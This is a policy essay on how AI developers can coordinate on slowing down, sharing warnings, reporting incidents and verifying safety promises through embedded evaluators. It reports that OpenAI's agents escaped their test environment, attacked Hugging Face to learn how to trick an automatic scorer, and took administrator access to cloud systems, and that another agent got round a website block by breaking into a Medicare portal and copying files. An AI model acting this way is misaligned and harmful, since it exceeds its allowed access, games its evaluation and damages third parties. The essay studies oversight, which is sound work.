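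Suppose each week of slowing down costs a developer $20 million, and two rivals would both like to slow down for ten weeks. A developer that commits to all ten weeks risks $200 million if its rival doesn't slow down. If it instead commits to one week and waits for its rival to respond, it risks $20 million. But this takes longer, and the rival may copy the cheap early steps and stop before the expensive ones.

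President Kennedy used a similar method in June 1963, when he announced that the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which, as The New Indian Express points out, were the ones nobody could reliably detect from a distance.

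Admitting evaluators resembles giving up atmospheric nuclear tests. A company can announce it in a sentence, and the evaluators can tell the public whether they have desks and access. The company gives up relatively little by admitting them, and doing so doesn't let a rival overtake it. If the rival backs out, the company can reconsider. Altman could therefore match Amodei's offer the same day, although thezvi reports that the access has so far been less than the two companies promised.

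The speed of AI development is hard for rivals to measure, much as underground nuclear tests were hard to detect. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the trouble with pacing is that "no one knows what that means" or how to put it into effect. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Without a unit of measurement, a rival can't know what would count as an equal response. If Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks and OpenAI did the same, the delay might set one company back far more than the other because they could be at different stages. A company could also announce a delay that it had already planned for other reasons.

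OpenAI released its statement hours after Amodei's second essay and matched neither the delay nor the 14-day wait. The wait would be much easier to copy because it has a fixed length and a clear starting point. A rival could adopt the 14-day wait and offer to extend it to 21 days if Anthropic did too. Evaluators inside both companies could then check whether anyone had used the new model for forbidden research, if the companies agreed on how to distinguish safety work from capability work.

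## Sharing warnings and responding to incidents together

A developer can warn its rivals about a danger without slowing down or asking them to. It doesn't need a common measure of progress, and it usually gives up little by sending the warning. It often benefits too, since a rival's accident can lead to strict rules for everyone.

The earlier formula for repeated choices shows how much this helps. Suppose two developers each find one flaw per round that also affects the other. Sending a warning lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1, and receiving one raises it by 1. If both share, each gets 0.9. A developer that stays silent while the other shares gets 1, and if both stay silent, each gets 0. Sharing can last if δ, the value of the next round relative to this one, is at least (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0), or 0.1. In the prisoner's dilemma about slowing down, δ had to be at least 1/2.

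Legal risk can remove this advantage. If expected legal costs raise the cost of a warning to 0.8, each developer gets only 0.2 when both share, and δ must be at least 0.8. The formula also assumes that a developer soon notices when its rival stops sharing, which is doubtful because a company that hides a flaw looks just like one that hasn't found any.

### Why companies keep quiet

Companies share less information when they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is a non-profit supported by the largest American AI developers.

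Developers' fear of legal consequences for disclosing an incident is realistic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that after OpenAI admitted its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and other states asked it to preserve documents. The states had good reason to investigate, but another company's lawyers might conclude that saying less about its own incidents is safer.

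The first company to admit a fault can also seem like the worst offender when its rivals just haven't checked for the same fault. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety information. To explain why an agent misbehaved, a company may have to reveal how it trained the agent. A warning detailed enough to help defenders may also help attackers.

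### What software makers and banks do

Software researchers deal with the last problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, generally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, the maker can leave the flaw unfixed. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

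This works less well for AI models. A jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, may work on several companies' models, so the finder has to warn all of those companies. Some jailbreaks may have no reliable fix after 90 days, and nobody can repair every copy of an open-weight model.

Banks set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center in 1999 to share warnings that concern many companies at once, and it now has thousands of members. A bank can report an attack anonymously, and the others can check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Banks compete for customers, but they gain little when a rival is attacked, because the attackers may use what they learn against other banks.

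Members can still receive warnings without sharing any. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn predicted this in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), using an economic model in which companies share too little unless they are rewarded for it. Public figures on how much each bank contributes are scarce. A US government programme for exchanging signs of cyberattacks offers some evidence, though it covers many industries. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of signs shared had fallen by 93 per cent in two years, partly because a major contributor had stopped sharing. A programme with many members can therefore still depend heavily on a few of them.

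### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers have a much smaller version of the banks' centre, the Frontier Model Forum. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

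| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in models | Jailbreaks, or training data that someone has deliberately corrupted |
| Threats to models | People trying to steal or manipulate a model, and signs of how they work |
| Dangerous capabilities | Helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

Members may use what they receive for nine safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards or repairing their own systems. The Forum also has legal and technical arrangements to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

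Suppose a Forum member's AI agents have been getting out of their test environment. The company first has to detect this with its own monitoring. Its staff then classify the problem, which probably counts as a dangerous capability because the agents are acting autonomously. They also decide whether it is serious enough to report to a government. The Forum recommends reporting most near misses only through voluntary channels, so that more serious reports don't get lost among them. That concern is reasonable, although the Forum's members would also benefit from having fewer legal duties.

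The company can then notify the other five members, which can search for the same problem and strengthen their defences. Afterwards, the members can review what happened and use what they learn to develop shared tests or guidance. But the agreement doesn't cover the outside companies and governments whose systems the agents might enter.

The Frontier Model Forum has published little about how often its members share warnings. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information about security flaws, as well as collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that these had helped them improve their models. It gave neither the number of warnings nor an example of an attack that a warning had prevented. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this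 problem* noted that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum* relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models. If the report is right, close competitors can share information quickly. It is weaker evidence that they would share a warning that embarrassed the sender, because sharing these signs had an obvious commercial benefit. The Forum could make members' contributions easier to judge by publishing how many warnings each sends, without revealing what the warnings contain.

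### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack tested how well companies could reconstruct an incident when none of them had all the information. Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Axios and Forlini, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or published what |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
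| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff on call decide not to stop the test. |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI receives another internal alert and finds evidence that its agents were responsible. |
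| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility. |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account. |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the attack at Black Hat, a security conference. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report. METR and Redwood Research publish a separate analysis. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was useful even though the company couldn't yet name the attacker. In it, Hugging Face told users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists. Meanwhile, OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but hadn't connected them to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

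The delay also left OpenAI exposed. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw that eventually gave them administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems.

OpenAI warned others once it knew the cause. OpenAI (2026) said it had told the maker of the faulty software its agents had used to reach the internet, and was directly notifying the owners of other services the agents had used. These notices followed the usual practice of first telling the people who can fix a problem.

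Hugging Face had more trouble getting help from AI companies during the emergency. It wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work. Developers could arrange such access for large online services before the next attack, with checks to keep attackers from using it.

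Several outside groups helped with the review. OpenAI worked with CrowdStrike, a security company, to check what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work.

METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's July explanation that its agents broke in to obtain the answers to a hacking test. They found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. A developer that knew only OpenAI's explanation might have protected the answers but not the scorer.

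But OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the week of 7 to 13 July. This left out the warning signs from May and June, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the test continue. METR wants independent investigators to look further back to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and that a narrower first one could establish basic facts sooner.

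After the news, OpenAI's rivals also checked their own systems. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the attack and found no similar intrusions into Australian sites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Anthropic could do this without a joint decision or any change to its training schedule.

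### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to warn the Australian government. In mid-June, one of its agents was researching public spending on medicines when a website blocked its access to some data. The agent got into an old statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The government believes the agent didn't access any personal information.

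OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August. The same day, Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), warned that AI agents might find and exploit weaknesses in online services. The agency didn't know that this had already happened to a government portal.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a general address for researchers to report security flaws, which officials reportedly checked once a day. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the government had received no formal notice by then. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate learned of the intrusion only on 15 September. The prime minister told the public eight days later.

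In a smaller incident at METR, someone stole a key that gave access to an AI company's models. METR alerted the company directly and kept it informed during the investigation (METR, 2026). METR already had a working relationship with the company, whereas OpenAI apparently had no suitable contact for the portal, or didn't use one.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. This suggests that faster detection mattered at least as much as a greater willingness to report.

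### What a duty to notify would change

Developers can currently decide for themselves whether to report such intrusions. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the Australian parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report them (Jose, 2026, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

If every developer had been required to notify a named government contact within 72 hours of discovering an intrusion, ASD would have heard about the Medicare case by 14 August instead of 15 September. If the intrusion happened on 15 June, this would have cut the delay from 92 days to 60. Almost all of the remaining delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice what its agent had done, so a deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't have shortened it. Companies might have less reason to look for intrusions if finding one created new duties, so a duty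 to report works best alongside a duty to monitor.

In the Hugging Face case, the same rule would have changed very little in July, because OpenAI accepted responsibility the day after it found the evidence. A duty to report near misses might have helped more. If OpenAI had told other developers on 27 June about agents escaping their limits, they would have had two weeks to check their own tests before the attack peaked. The warning would have helped Hugging Face only if someone had passed it on. The staff who saw the alert didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have reported it. A reporting rule would need a clear trigger, such as any unauthorised internet access, that didn't depend on how serious staff thought the incident was.

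On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare case. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the reviewers recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by set deadlines. They also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. The government plans to create a regulator that can impose large penalties, but it hasn't yet defined a reportable incident or said how quickly companies must report one.

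The protections could make companies much more willing to report. American aviation has used a similar system since 1976. Pilots who report their own mistakes within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as the mistake was unintentional and didn't involve a crime or an accident. NASA runs the system and removes the names before sharing the reports.

Critics could reasonably fear that careless developers would escape punishment by reporting quickly. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI suggested a narrower protection, which would limit how regulators could use information a company volunteers but, in principle, still let them act on evidence they found elsewhere. If the protection is too narrow, though, it won't reassure companies. The government's November announcement didn't mention any such protection.

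Reporting deadlines also have to allow for mistakes. The Forum warns that if a report must explain the cause, companies will either send unreliable explanations or miss the deadline. The Hugging Face case supports this, since OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents acted as they did was at best incomplete. A first notice could give only the systems affected, the time of the intrusion and what the victim should do, and the company could explain the cause weeks later.

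### What the Paris call adds

According to BetaKit, the companies that signed the Paris call promised early warnings partly so they could work out collective responses to new threats. The promise extends to governments and some companies outside the Forum, including Hugging Face, but not to Google or Meta, which belong to the Forum.

The call doesn't set a deadline for warnings or create a body to receive them. Australia wasn't among the governments on either published list of signatories, so even a company that kept its promise might not have thought the promise covered the Medicare portal. The signatories could fix part of this without negotiating another agreement. They could keep a list of emergency contacts at developers, large online services and any government that wanted to join, which would have given OpenAI someone to call in August.

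## Checking whether promises are kept

The companies that signed the Paris call promised to warn others about dangers early, but if one of them stays silent about a flaw, the rest may never find out. Most safety promises have this weakness. Whether a company keeps a promise that has become burdensome depends partly on how likely others are to notice a breach and what it would lose if they did.

### When breaking a promise pays

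Let *g* be what a company gains by breaking a promise, *p* the probability that others detect the breach, and *F* what the company loses if they do. Breaking the promise doesn't pay if

*g* ≤ *p* × *F*.

Suppose a company gains $100 million by skipping a safety test, and others have a 20 per cent chance of finding out. The penalty *F* must then be at least $500 million. If the chance of detection rises to 50 per cent, $200 million is enough. If others instead check four times a year, with an independent 20 per cent chance each time, they will detect a lasting breach 59 per cent of the time, and *F* can fall to about $170 million. Better checking is especially useful to developers because nobody has the authority to impose a very harsh penalty on them.

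*F* is now mostly damage to a company's reputation. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic itself judged whether it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that a breach carried no other outside penalty. If that damage came to $150 million in the example, others would need at least a two-in-three chance of detecting the breach. Lawsuits can add to *F*. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit over incidents does little to deter a company from breaking a promise when the breach seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

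Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose five developers agree to a limit, and each has a 1 per cent chance every month of being wrongly accused of breaking it. Over a year, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. If members respond to an accusation by leaving, the agreement could easily collapse within a year even if nobody cheats.

Most accusations could be false even if cheating is fairly common. Suppose that each month a member has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the limit and about a 1 per cent chance of being falsely accused, and that others detect 20 per cent of breaches. The member then has a 0.2 per cent chance of being correctly accused, so only about one accusation in six is correct.

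If a second, independent inspection wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of false accusations, the chance of a confirmed false accusation in a year would fall from 45 per cent to about 6 per cent. But if it also failed to confirm a fifth of the real breaches, the chance of detection would fall from 20 to 16 per cent, and *F* would have to rise from $500 million to $625 million. Members therefore need to decide in advance how much evidence they require before anyone leaves.

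### What outsiders can check

Some promises are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What an outsider can examine | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | The text and its date | Whether the company follows it |
| Run a safety test | The method and results | Whether the test was hard enough |
| Secure a model's weights | The defences, and attempts to break through them | Whether a thief could find another way in |
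| Limit training compute | Chips, electricity use and records of training runs | How much more the company gets from the same computing power |
| Limit the rate of AI-driven research | Various partial signs | What to measure |

It can be hard to hold a company to a published document if the company rewrites it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, though the policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" in the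 original promise. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but its main list of revisions didn't mention it. An agreement between developers would need a text that no member could edit alone.

A safety test can be out of date or too easy. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test an agent that works for hours. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can run rigorous tests, and that their results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards. A company that knows the questions could also train its model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that prevents this by hiding the evaluator's prompts from Google.

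A company's promise to protect its model's weights is hard to check. The weights are the numbers the model has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. Testers can try to steal them, but if they fail, a more skilled thief might still succeed. The company also can't publish a full account of its defences without helping thieves.

Computing power is easier to count. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

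chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak in use × seconds.

To check whether a developer has kept to a limit on the computing power used to train a model, an inspector can compare the company's records with its stock of chips and its electricity bills. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A fixed limit restricts capability less as training methods improve. If a new technique halves the computing power needed for a given capability, a developer can keep to the limit and still train a model that would once have needed twice the permitted amount.

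A promise to devote a share of computing power also has to specify the total. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that research, later claimed that the company hadn't kept the pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that in 2024 Altman reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources for safety measures. The two promises differ because, if a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20 per cent of the original amount is only 2 per cent of the new total. Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute without knowing which total to use and how much of it the safety teams had received.

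A limit on the rate of AI-driven research is hardest to check because developers haven't agreed how to measure that rate. The share of research tasks that AI performs seems a natural choice, but it can mislead. If AI performs a share *a* of the tasks and does them *k* times as fast as people, and the tasks follow one another, the work as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

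A company where AI does 90 per cent of the tasks twice as fast works about 1.8 times as fast as before, and so does a company where AI does half the tasks ten times as fast. A limit on the share of tasks AI may do would therefore restrict the first company more, even though both have sped up by the same amount.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is no more reliable. METR's *Featured Research* includes a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this effect, and respondents would have a reason to understate it if high figures could slow their company down. Benchmarks measure the results of research more directly, but a company can choose ones that make its progress look slow. A waiting period like the one Anthropic has adopted avoids some of these problems, because an inspector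 can check it without measuring the speed of research.

### Scoring companies from the outside

Several groups have graded companies on their safety promises or on how well they manage risk. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises of 2023 into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

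The study counts only what companies disclose, so a zero for security doesn't prove that a company's weights are easy to steal. A company that describes its weaker defences can outscore one that keeps excellent defences secret. Some of the spread in scores is probably because Palantir and Scale AI, which signed the same promises as OpenAI, are not mainly model developers.

For the Seoul commitments, METR keeps a list of the safety policies that companies have published. By December 2025 it had found 12, from 20 signatories. The list is reliable evidence of who has published a policy, but it doesn't show whether the policies are any good or whether the companies follow them.

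In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the content of those twelve policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A policy that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. But the criteria went beyond what companies had promised at Seoul, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promise.

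The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a broader scope. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies in six areas, using public documents and companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its preparations to prevent an existential catastrophe.

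The survey brings in information that outsiders might miss, but the experts have to take much of it on trust. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidate. It also said it published their findings "where possible and relevant", which gives it room to leave some out. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral judge either, but it gave the grading to an outside panel.

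| Study | What it scores | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' conduct against the White House promises | 83% for OpenAI; just over half on average | Counts only public evidence |
| METR's list | Whether companies have published a safety policy | 12 policies | Doesn't measure compliance |
| Stelling and colleagues | The content of 12 safety policies | 8% to 35% | Scores what companies wrote, not what they did |
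| AI Safety Index | Eight companies' safety practices | C+ to D− | Relies on expert judgement and companies' own answers |

The scores differ so much mainly because the standards differ. OpenAI scored 83 per cent on promises it could largely keep by carrying on as before, while no company scored above 35 per cent by the standards of other dangerous industries. A high compliance score is therefore weak evidence of safety if the promise required little change.

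Scorers can at least make their judgements easy to challenge by explaining them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives a reason for each point it awards. For example, it awards a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how site owners can opt out. But if scores start to affect sales or regulation, companies will learn to write whatever earns points. thezvi argues that a determined company could easily game any required risk report, and says that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeps another for its own use.

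### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see much of what the company doesn't publish. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents, help assess whether a company's training methods produce aligned models, and verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. He considers them the key to verifying any promise about pacing. AVERI, an auditing institute run by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, argues that credible audits need deep access to private information, according to MINT Research. From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission such audits and publish summaries.

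Earlier outside evaluators had much less freedom. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's first work with AI companies as informal pilots, in which the companies made no formal commitment to give it access. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this at the top of its post, so readers could take it into account when judging the findings.

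After the September pledges, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, carried by CNA. Anthropic then became more flexible. The table shows what the two companies had announced by December 2026.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
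|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Test models and their safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
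| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
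| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the original idea. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company can't veto METR's findings. It can remove narrowly defined information, but METR may then publicly dispute the removal without revealing the removed information.

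OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

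That rule protects readers from office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI influence over what readers learn. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessor's team and choose whom they interview. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

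Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

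OpenAI gave evaluators access to source code, training data and monitoring systems when particular assessments required it, but this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog, Zvi welcomes the four assessments but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first task on Amodei's list, and it matters most to a rival deciding whether to trust OpenAI's promises.

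Outside testers can find problems even with limited access. METR's *Updates* reports that in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents after testing it for three weeks. In October and November, METR also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, including the part on the risks of automating AI research.

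A few evaluators may not be able to monitor a whole company. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

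Krell's objection is based on simple probability. If one in every 1,000 internal records contains evidence of a broken promise, evaluators who read 200 records at random have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Reading 1,000 raises the chance to 63 per cent, which in the earlier example would cut the loss needed to deter a breach from about $550 million to $160 million. Evaluators can greatly improve their chances if they know where to look, though a company can also greatly reduce them by hiding records.

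AI can read far more records than people can, but it makes mistakes. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An evaluator that relies heavily on such agents could miss a breach or raise a false alarm.

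### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and no law currently requires them to keep any. OpenAI could drop an inconvenient evaluator by letting a contract of a few weeks or months expire, which would attract less attention than a dismissal. Long appointments that a company couldn't end on its own would give evaluators more freedom to criticise.

Employees may also fear talking to evaluators. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi, OpenAI said the dismissals concerned improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other staff might now say less. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that while at OpenAI he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements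 in their access, and had asked colleagues why they had to do so after Altman's public promise.

On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that a frontier developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds.

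Accenture appears to fail the second condition. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a business alliance with the consulting company that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. If an Accenture evaluator embarrassed Anthropic, the alliance could suffer. Anthropic defends the evaluator partnership as a way to start urgent work quickly, and says that a shared pool or governments should fund evaluators in the long term. Its blog post announcing the partnership also said that the deal wasn't exclusive and that Accenture would evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it would still be evaluating companies that pay it.

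Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and The Straits Times reported that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort. Some critics have overstated these ties. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, for example, describes a $1 billion payment from Anthropic to Accenture over five years rather than an investment by both companies.

The American Conservative also claims that METR receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR doesn't name the foundation as a supporter, but its list is incomplete, so the omission doesn't disprove the claim. The two are indirectly connected through the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team before becoming independent in late 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million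 in grants to the center in 2022.

METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't seem to need the companies' money. But it receives "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, and it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. A company could therefore put pressure on METR by withdrawing access. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, adds in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with the developers for staff. Some evaluators may also hope to work for a developer later, which gives them another reason to avoid offending one.

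Goodfire builds tools to help OpenAI's researchers, so it is a poor choice to judge whether those researchers keep OpenAI's promises. Zvi thinks its work there looks much like a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests it values its independence, but the conflict of interest remains.

There is good evidence from another industry that who pays auditors affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned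 auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. The auditors also measured something with an agreed unit and a legal limit, which AI evaluators often lack. But developers could copy most of the design by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified evaluators, because random assignment achieves little if only two or three organisations can do the job.

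### Review by rivals

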